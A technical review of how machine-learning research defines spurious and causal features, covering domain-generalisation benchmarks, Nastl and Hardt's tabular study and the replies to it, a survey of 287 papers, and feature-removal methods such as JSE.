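| Insecure code | harmful answers among coherent ones | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% and 92.3% of code vulnerable |
| Bad medical advice | harmful answers among coherent ones | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 and 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial advice | probability of a right-leaning answer on other topics | 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 and 0.99 out of 5 |

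The financial example is the closest to ordinary data because it uses posts that people wrote on Reddit. The model's probability of a right-leaning answer was 0.336 before fine-tuning, so GRASP removed a little over half of the drift. The score for financial content was 1.69 before fine-tuning, so GRASP reduced but did not eliminate the harm that training on these posts did to the model's advice.

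GRASP treats the dominant direction of change in the weights as spurious without estimating any effect on the label, because its assumptions imply that the unwanted trait will dominate. If the task were narrow enough to change the weights mainly in one direction, GRASP could remove the task instead of the trait. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the direction and using domain knowledge to decide whether to remove it.

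## Tests on real data whose causal structure is unknown

Hospital and survey records contain no planted features, and researchers usually cannot change a person's education to see whether a diagnosis changes with it. They can still test whether a model limited to causes predicts better in a new environment, which is the practical benefit expected from the causal definition. They usually train the model on some environments and measure its accuracy on a held-out one.

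### The image benchmark DomainBed

The first large tests of this kind compared training methods on images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) observed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that published methods used different networks, datasets and rules for choosing settings, so nobody could tell which gains came from the methods themselves. They built a test bed, DomainBed, and used it to compare nine methods, including ERM and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), on the same seven image datasets. They held out one domain at a time and trained on the others, which took 45,900 networks in total. No method consistently outperformed ERM, which also beat the best previously published average accuracy on four datasets.

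| Dataset | Best earlier result | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 65.5% | 67.5% |

The table makes ERM look slightly better than it should, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work on PACS and VLCS. The comparison within DomainBed is fairer because every method there used the same network.

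Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also pointed out that choosing a method's settings, such as the penalty weight in IRM, requires an assumption about the new domain. Choosing by accuracy on held-out pictures from the training domains assumes that the new domain resembles them. Holding out each training domain in turn assumes that all the domains come from one larger population. They do not consider it valid benchmarking to choose settings by accuracy in the test domain.

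Later papers still accept this result. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) cites the finding that careful ERM can match or exceed many specialised methods. But scores on image benchmarks have become harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that pretrained weights may leak information about the test domain, and *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) raises the same worry about training data from the web. For example, sketches are not a new domain for a network already trained on millions of them.

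What changes between the domains also matters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the pictures but probably not how a picture relates to its label. For example, a sketch of a dog still shows a dog. *OoD Bench* (2022) calls this diversity shift and contrasts it with correlation shift, where the relation between a feature and the label changes, as colour does in Colored MNIST. Most research had used datasets dominated by diversity shift, which hardly test whether a method can drop an unstable feature. Zhou and colleagues expect specialised methods to do better on datasets like Colored MNIST than on DomainBed's other datasets, but the gain can be small even on Colored MNIST. In their version of it, IRM beat ERM by 72% to 69% with 500 training images and by 91% to 90% with 2,000.

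### Sorting the columns of sixteen tables

DomainBed compares methods meant to find stable features, but it cannot show whether causal features would have done better, because nobody has a list of the causes in a photograph. Tables have named columns, so an expert can at least try to write such a list. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks came from TableShift, a benchmark of tables with natural differences between domains.

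They sorted the features by three rules, after consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner.

1. A feature is causal if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it.
2. A feature is arguably causal if it is causal, if it affects the label but the reverse is also possible, or if an effect on the label is plausible but uncertain.
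3. A feature is anti-causal if the label almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

The first list is meant to contain few mistakes but may leave out real causes. The second is meant to cover all the direct causes in the table but may include other features. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
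| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 | none |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

In the diabetes task, a model predicts from a health survey whether a person has a diabetes diagnosis, and the domains are racial groups. The four causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The 17 arguably causal features include these four and obesity, diet, alcohol, exercise, current smoking and mental health. Obesity and a poor diet raise the risk of diabetes, but a diagnosis can also affect both, because insulin treatment can cause weight gain and people who know they have diabetes have a reason to eat better. The survey records only one value for each feature, so a single column mixes the two directions of causation.

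The six anti-causal features are high blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attack, stroke and health insurance. Nastl and Hardt include insurance because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get covered. But the label is a diagnosis, and insured people may be more likely to see a doctor who makes one, so insurance could also affect the label.

Former smoking raises a similar doubt if the column records people who have quit, since some of them may have quit because of the diagnosis. The doubt is much smaller if the column records anyone who has ever smoked. Even sex is disputed, because some researchers deny that a trait nobody can change counts as a cause. The correct list therefore depends on the wording of survey questions and on a philosophical dispute, as well as on medicine.

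### All features against the causes

For each task and each list of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model on the training domain, from tree ensembles to neural networks. They tried 50 settings per method, chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domain, and measured accuracy in both domains. The main results are based on 42,000 trained models.

In all 16 tasks, models trained on all the features had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domain, allowing for statistical error. Models trained on the arguably causal features came next, and those trained on only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, these last models mostly predicted the more common label.

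In seven tasks, models using all the features lost significantly less accuracy on moving to the new domain than models using only the causal features. The causal features led to a smaller drop only for hospital mortality. The drop was smaller there because the model always predicted the more common label.

The size of the advantage varies greatly. In the diabetes task, the plotted accuracies in the new domain differ by only about one percentage point, including that of a rule that gives everyone the same answer. All of them are four or five points lower than in the original domain, because diabetes is more common in the new one. In the income task, the spread is around 20 points.

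Most of the gap comes from leaving out the doubtful features. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) ran five methods on TableShift tasks with the same lists of features. The table gives each method's average accuracy in the new domains. Group DRO gives more weight to training domains with larger errors, and VREx penalises differences in error between training domains.

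| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

XGBoost, the best method, scores only 0.3 points lower with the arguably causal features than with the full table, but 7 points lower with only the causal features. Three of the five methods score slightly higher with the arguably causal features than with the full table. These averages come from randomly chosen settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt compared tuned models, so they do not overturn the original result. They do suggest that limiting a model to features that might be causes lowers performance only a little, while limiting it to features that are certain to be causes lowers it a lot.

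Five of the 16 tasks had anti-causal features. Predictions from these features alone were no better than a constant guess in the training domain, and in two tasks they were extremely bad in the new domain. But adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. Like the cough score, anti-causal features can add information about cases that the causes leave uncertain.

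### Discovery algorithms, causal training and sorting errors

If experts are unreliable, an algorithm might sort the features better. Nastl and Hardt tried invariant causal prediction, which looks for features whose joint relation to the label is the same in every environment. They also tried two classic algorithms, PC and FCI, which infer causal arrows from conditional independences.

| Algorithm | Tasks tried | Tasks where it reported a cause |
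|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | 6 | 1 |
| PC | 14 | 4 |
| FCI | 14 | 1 |

When the algorithms reported any causes, they reported very few, and models trained on those causes never beat models trained on the arguably causal list. PC identified occupation and the number of weeks worked in the past year as causes of unemployment. Occupation is a plausible cause, but people work fewer weeks because they are unemployed.

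IRM and four related methods need at least two training domains, which eight of the tasks had. None of these five methods beat an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features on any of these tasks. In three tasks, IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of ordinary models trained on one of the causal lists. Nastl and Hardt suggest that IRM may have found a similar set of features or may just have predicted poorly.

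They also used another 468,000 models to check whether sorting errors could explain the main result. Removing any one feature from the causal list did not produce a model that beat the one using the full table, except in the ASSISTments task, which involves predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Adding any one feature to the arguably causal list gave similar or better accuracy in the new domain. They then drew 500 random subsets of features per task, and only a few, all in ASSISTments, gave significantly better results than the full table.

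All the subsets that did better in ASSISTments lacked the column for the skill being tested, such as rounding. The skill plainly affects whether a student gets the answer right, so models did better without a cause of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this result.

The random subsets are stronger evidence in small tables than in large ones. The diabetes table has over 33 million possible subsets, so 500 draws could easily miss the true causes. But the seven columns on childhood lead exposure have only 128 subsets, and 500 draws probably covered nearly all of them. In that task, a mistake in sorting the columns can hardly explain why the causal list failed to win.

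Nastl and Hardt state that their results do not contradict the theory. The theory's guarantee for causal models concerns the worst case, so testing on a single new domain per task cannot refute it. They argue that tables like these are unlikely to meet the theory's assumptions, such as that all direct causes are recorded and that they affect the label in the same way everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. Nastl and Hardt conclude that supporters of causal methods now have to produce real datasets where the methods help, and they suggest some candidates, including the prediction of pneumonia deaths outside hospitals.

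Their partial explanation for this result is that if the domains differ only in how common each kind of case is, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. This is true if "kind of case" refers to the features alone, which is covariate shift, or if the features fully determine the label, but it can fail otherwise. For example, if 60% of people with certain features are ill, the best guess for them is "ill", but doubling the weight of the healthy cases leaves only 43% ill, so the best guess becomes "healthy".

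### Whether the supposed causes were stable

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much each feature's relation to the label changes between domains. They looked at three tasks with especially large gaps between the causal and full models (income, public health coverage and voting). The relation changed most for many of the features labelled causal or arguably causal, including place of birth and race for income, and age for public coverage, while it barely changed for many of the other features. A model with all the features could therefore rely on stable features that the causal model excluded.

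Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the causal labels were wrong or there were hidden confounders. But the relation between the target and a single cause can also shift when every mechanism is constant and every cause is recorded, because the theory predicts a stable relation only between the target and all its direct causes together. For example, if age and income both affect coverage, and older people are richer in one state than in another, then age alone will predict coverage differently in the two states. The plots therefore show that many supposed causes were individually unstable, but not that they were mislabelled.

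They also ran a synthetic experiment with the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise of variance 1

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of features they call non-causal, and s controls the shift. Training used s = 1. With s = 1 in the test data too, a model with all the features beat a model with x alone. With s = −1, the causal model won.

If r is independent of x and has mean zero, the causal model's squared error is 1 + s²B and the full model's is 1 + (1 − s)²B, where B is the variance of b·r. The errors are equal at s = 1/2, so the causal model is more accurate once the contribution of r falls below half its training strength, well before it reverses.

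The experiment is weak evidence about causes, though, because r appears in the equation that produces y. Under the usual reading of a structural equation, this makes r a direct cause of y whose effect changes. The experiment does show that unstable features can do harm, whatever their causal status.

They also object that Nastl and Hardt did not check whether features were stable before calling them causal. Such a check would have removed some bad predictors, but it would also have turned the study into a test of the stability definition.

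### Shifts in hidden confounders

Reddy and colleagues accept that ERM rivals the specialised methods and that extra non-causal features help. They attribute both puzzling results to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. In their food-stamp example, a state's economic policies may influence both household income and who receives food stamps.

The problem appears in an example with one feature X and one hidden confounder U, whose average differs between environments. Within each environment the label rises with X, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downward. IRM, VREx and Group DRO behaved much like this line. Giving the model summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean and spread of X, recovered the upward slope, and adding a feature that reflects U improved the predictions further.

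We can calculate the benefit of such a proxy in the earlier example, where unrecorded poverty H raises both dust exposure and illness. Suppose the clinic also records rent arrears W, which equal H plus noise of variance 1 and do not affect the lungs. The table gives the squared error in a region where average poverty is higher by t.

| Rule | Error |
|---|---|
| causal effect of dust only | 2 + t² |
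| regression on dust | 1.5 + t²/4 |
| regression on dust and rent arrears | 1.33 + t²/9 |

The arrears column is spurious under the causal definition, yet adding it makes the model more accurate and less sensitive to the shift. This supports the explanation of why the full tables did well.

The theorem that Reddy and colleagues offer is less convincing. Let φ(X) be the representation the model learns, Ŷ its prediction, and E the environment. Mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. They state that if a hidden confounder influences both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X, then

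I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

The left side is the information the prediction carries about the label. The first term on the right is the information the representation carries within environments, and the last is the information the prediction leaves unused. They conclude from this that a model should learn relationships specific to each environment rather than a single invariant one. The conference slides, *When Shifts Happen*, restate the equation as a theorem.

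The equation does not hold in general, because it requires the representation to be as informative in the pooled data as it is within environments. The proof derives this from two inequalities, which bound the pooled information from above and below by the information within environments, but neither holds for every such graph. Suppose everyone in one region is poor and nobody in another is. In the poor region 90% of people have dusty jobs and 90% are ill, in the other region both figures are 10%, and dust itself has almost no effect on illness. In the pooled data, predicting illness from whether someone has a dusty job is then right 82% of the time, and the job carries about 0.32 bits of information about illness. Within each region it carries almost none, so the right side of the equation is close to zero.

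Their measurements of real data are also flawed. They estimate four kinds of shift in eight TableShift tasks, find that all are nonzero, and take this as a sign of hidden confounding. For the change in the relation between features and label, I(Y; E | X), seven of the eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13, but this quantity cannot exceed one bit when the label is binary. By the chain rule of information, the estimates of the other three measures imply values of I(Y; E | X) between about 0.02 and 0.42.

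Some shift of this kind probably remains in most of the tasks after the correction, but a hidden confounder is only one possible source. Reddy and colleagues themselves mention that states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, and a new rule changes how the label arises. Their case for proxies does not depend on the theorem and is the strongest part of the reply. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, a follow-up by Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, argues that tree ensembles such as XGBoost do well on these tables because they can infer stable environments from the data.

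### Benchmarks without the relevant shift

Another reply is that models relying on spurious features score well on the benchmarks because those features still predict the label in the test domain. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, propose detecting this by training many models and plotting each one's accuracy in the training domain against its accuracy in the test domain. If relying more on a spurious feature helped in the training domain and hurt in the test domain, the models that did best in the first should tend to do worse in the second. On most popular benchmarks the points instead rise along a line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that a shift able to expose reliance on spurious features should not produce a strong rising line, and they call benchmarks with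 such a line misspecified.

A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, says the shift must reverse the non-causal correlations in the new domain or make them much noisier. Weakening them slightly is not enough, because a weaker correlation may still help, as the cough did in moderately noisy clinics.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. It would score well on data from a test hospital where tubes were equally common, but it would fail on the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

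Salaudeen and colleagues audited image datasets and a collection of online comments, so their audit does not show that Nastl and Hardt's tabular datasets are misspecified in the same way. The two studies also have different purposes. To test whether a method can remove a shortcut, researchers need data where the shortcut fails, but data chosen for that reason cannot show how often shortcuts fail in practice. Nastl and Hardt used the domains that existing benchmarks supplied, which comes closer to measuring how often causal features help, though benchmarks are not a random sample of deployments.

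Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, then searched each benchmark's test domain for examples on which models that are more accurate in the training domain tend to be less accurate. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, chose the examples with one set of models and checked the result with another. The table shows the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower between the two accuracies.

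| Dataset | Test examples | Share in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 77% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 47% |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon), hospital 5 | 146,722 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 30% |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon), hospital 4 | 129,838 | 27% |
| Camera traps (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full test set and −0.60 in the selected subset. Among the camera-trap images, those selected often showed partly hidden animals or came from infrared cameras. The excluded images looked more like the training images, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation.

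These results show that a good average can hide a large group of cases on which models do worse as their training accuracy improves. They are weaker evidence that spurious features are responsible. Wrongly labelled examples could produce the same pattern, because a better model's predictions match wrong labels less often. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the most frequently misclassified examples show only a weak correlation, which makes label errors a less likely explanation but does not rule them out.

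Some image results do favour causal methods. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, divide the causal graphs used in this research by whether ERM across the training domains already finds features that work in every domain. Nastl and Hardt cite Salaudeen and Koyejo's results on Terra Incognita and on a version of PACS with an added spurious correlation as promising.

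### Whether mislabelling rescues the causal definition

If Nastl and Hardt sorted many features wrongly, their study is weak evidence about how real causes would have performed, but it suggests that the causal definition is hard to apply. They had named columns, published research on each topic and medical advice, which is more than most people have when they train a model. If their lists were still too inaccurate to test the theory, someone who needs such a list to build a model would probably struggle to make an accurate one. The objection to their sorting also relies on shifts that became visible only with labels from the new domain, which that person would not have.

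This does not make the causal definition false or useless. Two researchers sorting columns for 16 tasks can't know one disease as well as a specialist who has spent years on it, and the specialist might sort the columns much better. A correct list of causes can also fail to give a stable model. Class size affects learning in Tennessee, even if the effect is smaller in California, and the tested skill affects a student's answer even though the ASSISTments models did better without it.

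## How researchers define spurious features in practice

Nastl and Hardt had to list which features were causes before they could train a model on them. Most researchers who write about spurious features never make such a list. Bell and Wang read 287 papers to see how researchers justify calling a feature "spurious" without one.

### A count of 287 papers

Bell and Wang searched Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut". Limiting the search to papers with at least one citation and a free PDF gave 713 results. They drew 200 of these at random, discarded weak preprints and papers on other subjects, and kept 49. They found 16 more in the bibliographies of those papers. They each coded the 65 papers independently, then compared their readings and agreed on a set of categories. They and a research assistant then went through the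 other 513 papers, added 222, and found no need for new categories.

| Criterion | A model should use only correlations that ... | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | hold in unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | matter to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causal | are causal, by a formal definition or causal theory | 12 | 4% |

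The counts add up to more than 287 because a paper could fall under several criteria. They are also somewhat rough, since Bell and Wang kept about a quarter of the random sample but 43% of the remaining papers. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the second screening was probably less strict.

The causal share may be too low. The search terms leave out "confounder", which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, lists as another name for the same problem. Researchers who think in causal terms are probably the most likely to use it. The categories also overlap. Bell and Wang illustrate relevance with a phrase from *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, which calls a feature undesirable if it is "neither necessary nor sufficient for prediction". That paper defines both terms by what would happen if someone changed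 the feature, so its definition could also count as causal. But even if the true causal share were three times as high, it would still be the smallest.

A study of this kind shows what authors write, but not what they were thinking or whether they are right to avoid causal definitions. An author who calls a background "irrelevant" may have reached that view by asking whether changing the background would change the animal. Bell and Wang suggest that machine learning rarely uses causal methods because causal inference is very difficult, its advantages are hard to demonstrate, and other methods keep succeeding.

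### What the four common criteria mean

Whether a feature is relevant depends on the question the model has to answer. Singla and Feizi, whom Bell and Wang quote, found that flowers often appear in pictures of insects in ImageNet, a large image dataset. They called the flowers spurious because a flower is not part of an insect. In another ImageNet picture, a person holds up a fish, and the label is "tench". The person counts as irrelevant only because ImageNet has no label for anglers.

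*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* turns this into a formal definition. Someone first lists the features relevant to solving the task as intended, and any correlation between the label and another feature is then spurious. If the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, the background is spurious, but if the task is to sort them by habitat, the background is relevant and the body is spurious. This definition is closer to the causal one than it looks, because changing the task also changes the label, and the new label may have different causes.

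Generalisability is a less formal version of the stability definition. For example, researchers may test whether a classifier trained on photographs also recognises sketches. They seldom say which environments matter.

By the criterion of human-likeness, a feature is spurious if people would not rely on it. The usual example is an image classifier that recognises animals by fur texture, when people rely more on shape. One difficulty is that visual perception differs between societies, so there may be no single human way of seeing. Another is that many developers want medical systems to outperform doctors, which may require using signs that doctors miss.

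Researchers may reject a stable correlation because using it causes harm. Online abuse often targets minorities, so words such as "gay" predict toxic comments. A filter that relies on these words will remove harmless comments by the people it is supposed to protect. Bell and Wang describe this correlation as true, stable and non-spurious. On the causal definition, however, the word is spurious in harmless comments, because replacing it would not normally make them toxic.

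### One X-ray model and several objections

Bell and Wang use the pneumonia model from the three-hospital study to show how the criteria can lead to the same verdict for different reasons. That study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

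The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Test images | Trained on NIH | Trained on Mount Sinai | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.733 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Indiana | 0.725 | 0.756 | 0.815 |

Within either training hospital, the joint model did about as well as the model trained there alone. When the test set mixed patients from both, it scored 0.931. Much of that increase came from telling the hospitals apart, since a rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients by hospital scored 0.861. Pooling the data therefore made the model look much better than it was. It did not clearly make the model worse elsewhere. The joint model also had the highest score in Indiana, although with only 39 cases of pneumonia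 there, the differences between the models are uncertain.

Zech and colleagues then varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia. They drew samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the model performed about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model's score rose on new patients from those hospitals but not in Indiana.

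Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. They made their heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a prediction, for this network. The maps therefore show that markers such as the metal token can reveal the hospital, but not that the pneumonia model used the token. The popular account that the pneumonia model relied on the token, found in *The Clever Hans Mirage* and in Bell and Wang, goes slightly beyond this evidence.

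If the pneumonia model did use the token, all four common criteria would count against using it. The token is not part of the lungs, it may not help predict pneumonia in another hospital, a doctor would not diagnose pneumonia from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient. A developer's response would depend on which of these problems concerned them. A developer worried about relevance might crop the corner of the image, one worried about generalisability would test the model in a fourth hospital, and one worried about harm would count the missed cases.

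The criteria can also disagree. If only the two training hospitals used the model, and their pneumonia rates and habits stayed the same, the token would generalise well. A doctor would ignore the token but might reasonably consider the patient's ward, because pneumonia is more common in some wards than in others. Zech and colleagues found that a network could also recognise the department from the image. On the causal definition, the token is spurious in all these situations, because moving it does not affect the patient's lungs.

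*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested whether networks that rely on the same image regions as human experts also generalise better. The study used medical imaging tasks in which disease correlated with the hospital or the camera angle, and this correlation differed between the training and test data. Experts had marked the relevant region of some images, and several training methods discouraged the networks from using anything outside it. These methods improved accuracy on the test data, but the networks whose heat maps best matched the experts' markings were not consistently the most accurate.

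Part of the explanation may be that heat maps are a poor guide to which features a network uses. In a synthetic task, Viviano and colleagues trained one network on images with scrambled backgrounds, so it could not learn the shortcut in them. The network generalised well, but its heat maps still highlighted the shortcut. The study is therefore stronger evidence against judging models by their heat maps than it is evidence that human-like reasoning fails to generalise.

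### Working definitions in individual papers

Researchers still often use causal language to describe what a model should do. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), for example, compares ways of correcting models and calls for predictions based on "causally relevant features". But a method needs a definition that someone can apply to data, and researchers have supplied such definitions in different ways.

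One approach is to call a correlation causal if it holds in both training and testing, and spurious otherwise. Cho (2024) proposes this in the lecture notes *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, because people can rarely write down how a dataset arose, especially when it consists of photographs with millions of pixels. For example, in photographs from a forest, a bird usually sits near the centre with a branch below it, so the position of the branch helps a model detect birds. Indoors, birds sit in cages, so the branch no longer helps, but the bird's appearance still does.

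This rule would also make moonlight a cause of the tides, since that correlation is stable. Cho justifies the rule with a causal graph in which the input causes the label and both influence the environment. In this graph, pooling data from all environments without selection makes P(Y | X) equal to P(Y | do(X)). But the arrow from input to label is an assumption, and earlier in the chapter Cho reverses it for image classifiers, so that the label produces the image. The equality generally fails then, even if the correlation is stable. Cho also accepts that a model meant only for the forest should use the branch, which can reveal a bird half hidden by leaves.

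Javed, White and Bengio avoid this relabelling in *Learning Causal Models Online*, because a feature that has been stable so far may not remain so. Their algorithm keeps updating a linear model on the newest data and suppresses features whose weights keep changing. It needs the data in their original order but no environment labels. They tested it on a version of Colored MNIST in which the agreement between colour and label occasionally switched between 80% and 90%. When the correlation was then reversed, ordinary online learning scored 10%, while their method scored 75%, matching a version of invariant risk minimisation that was given the environment labels.

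Changing weights are an imperfect sign of instability. In the lung example, if the noise variance s² in the cough score rises from 1 to 4, the best weight on the cough falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but the best weight on dust rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Both weights change by 0.3, although only the cough's relation to the illness has changed. The paper also calls a model the "true causal model" if it predicts the label correctly on the complete data distribution, so a model could be causal without containing any causes. The paper's use of "causal" is therefore less careful for models than for features.

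Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, start from an ideal distribution in which the confounding is gone. Let 𝒜 contain every combination of the spurious variables. The ideal distribution gives equal weight to every pair of a label and a member of 𝒜, so cows and camels are equally common on grass and on sand. The robust features T(X) are the smallest summary of the input that keeps all the information about the label in this distribution. A learned representation T′(X) contains spurious features if

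H(T′(X) | T(X)) > 0

where H is the uncertainty that remains about T′(X) once T(X) is known. Knowing that a picture shows a cow leaves the background uncertain, so a representation that records the background contains a spurious feature.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can collect this ideal dataset. Someone must also already know what belongs in 𝒜, because the definition makes that judgement precise but does not replace it. If an analyst put dust exposure in 𝒜, the ideal distribution would make dust independent of the lung illness, and the definition would call dust spurious.

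Researchers often approximate the ideal distribution by dividing the data into groups and giving some groups more weight, but this cannot work if the groups are the wrong ones. Suppose there are two groups of animal photographs, with grass and sand equally common in each. In the first group, all the animals on grass and half of those on sand are cows. In the second, half of the animals on grass and none of those on sand are cows. However the two groups are weighted, cows remain 50 percentage points more common on grass than on sand. Zhou and colleagues' method therefore also changes the weights of individual examples within each group.

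The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* gives a formal definition in which every training example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, such as the background. Each pair (y, a) forms a group, and a common measure of success is accuracy on the group where the model does worst, for example waterbirds on land. Such attributes cause trouble because they predict the label in the training data, so the survey's word "non-predictive" fits them poorly. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. Once every example has an attribute label, researchers can measure how much a model relies on the attribute without knowing any causes, but the definition doesn't specify which attribute to label.

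### Where causal knowledge enters a removal method

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that depends on such labels. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers a trained network uses to represent each input. Earlier methods trained a classifier to recognise the spurious concept, such as grass, and erased whatever information the classifier used. But if most cows stand on grass, the classifier may recognise grass partly by the cows' horns, and these methods then erase information about the horns too.

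Joint Subspace Estimation (JSE) is meant to separate the task concept from the spurious concept before removing anything. Each training example needs a task label y_mt, such as the animal, and a spurious label y_sp, such as the background.

1. Fit two logistic regressions to the embeddings, one for each label, and force their weight vectors to be perpendicular.
2. Remove the task direction and fit both again, until no task direction is left. The spurious direction is now perpendicular to every task direction found.
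3. Remove this spurious direction from the original embeddings and start again, until no spurious direction is left.

A direction counts as spurious if it predicts the spurious label better than a constant guess, and better than it predicts the task label. If the columns of V are the spurious directions, the cleaned embedding is (I − VVᵀ)z, where z is the original. A new linear classifier then learns the task from the cleaned embeddings.

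The table shows accuracy in the worst group when the two labels agreed in 90% of the training examples. The tasks were to tell waterbirds from landbirds regardless of the background, recognise blond hair regardless of the person's sex (CelebA), and detect contradictions regardless of added exclamation marks (MNLI). INLP and LEACE are earlier methods that use only the spurious label to decide what to remove.

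| Method | Birds | Hair colour | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

JSE led by a large margin on the images but not on the text, where Holstege and colleagues suspect that the network had mixed the two concepts. On the bird images, LEACE removed too much. The classifier was then right on 61% and 79% of the two common combinations of bird and background, but on 91% and 95% of the two rare ones, apparently because it had begun to use each background as evidence for the bird that rarely appears with it.

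Causal knowledge enters JSE before the algorithm runs. Holstege and colleagues assume that separate features of the input, x_mt and x_sp, causally determine the two labels, so that the joint distribution is

p(y_mt | x_mt) · p(y_sp | x_sp) · p(x_mt, x_sp)

The two sets of features may be correlated, but the background must give no further information about the animal's label once the animal's pixels are known. This is plausible for clear photographs of birds. It fails in the lung example, because the cough gives information about the severity of the illness even when the dust exposure is known. Holstege and colleagues suggest future tests of two other assumptions, that the concepts occupy linear subspaces of the embeddings and that these subspaces are perpendicular, but those tests would not show whether the causal assumption holds.

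The user also supplies knowledge by deciding which concept is spurious. The regressions treat the two labels alike, and Holstege and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two loops made little difference. JSE would therefore remove the bird if a user labelled the background as the task and the bird as the spurious concept. Someone must also label every training example for the spurious concept, which is easy for exclamation marks but may take much more work for a concept that only a specialist can recognise.

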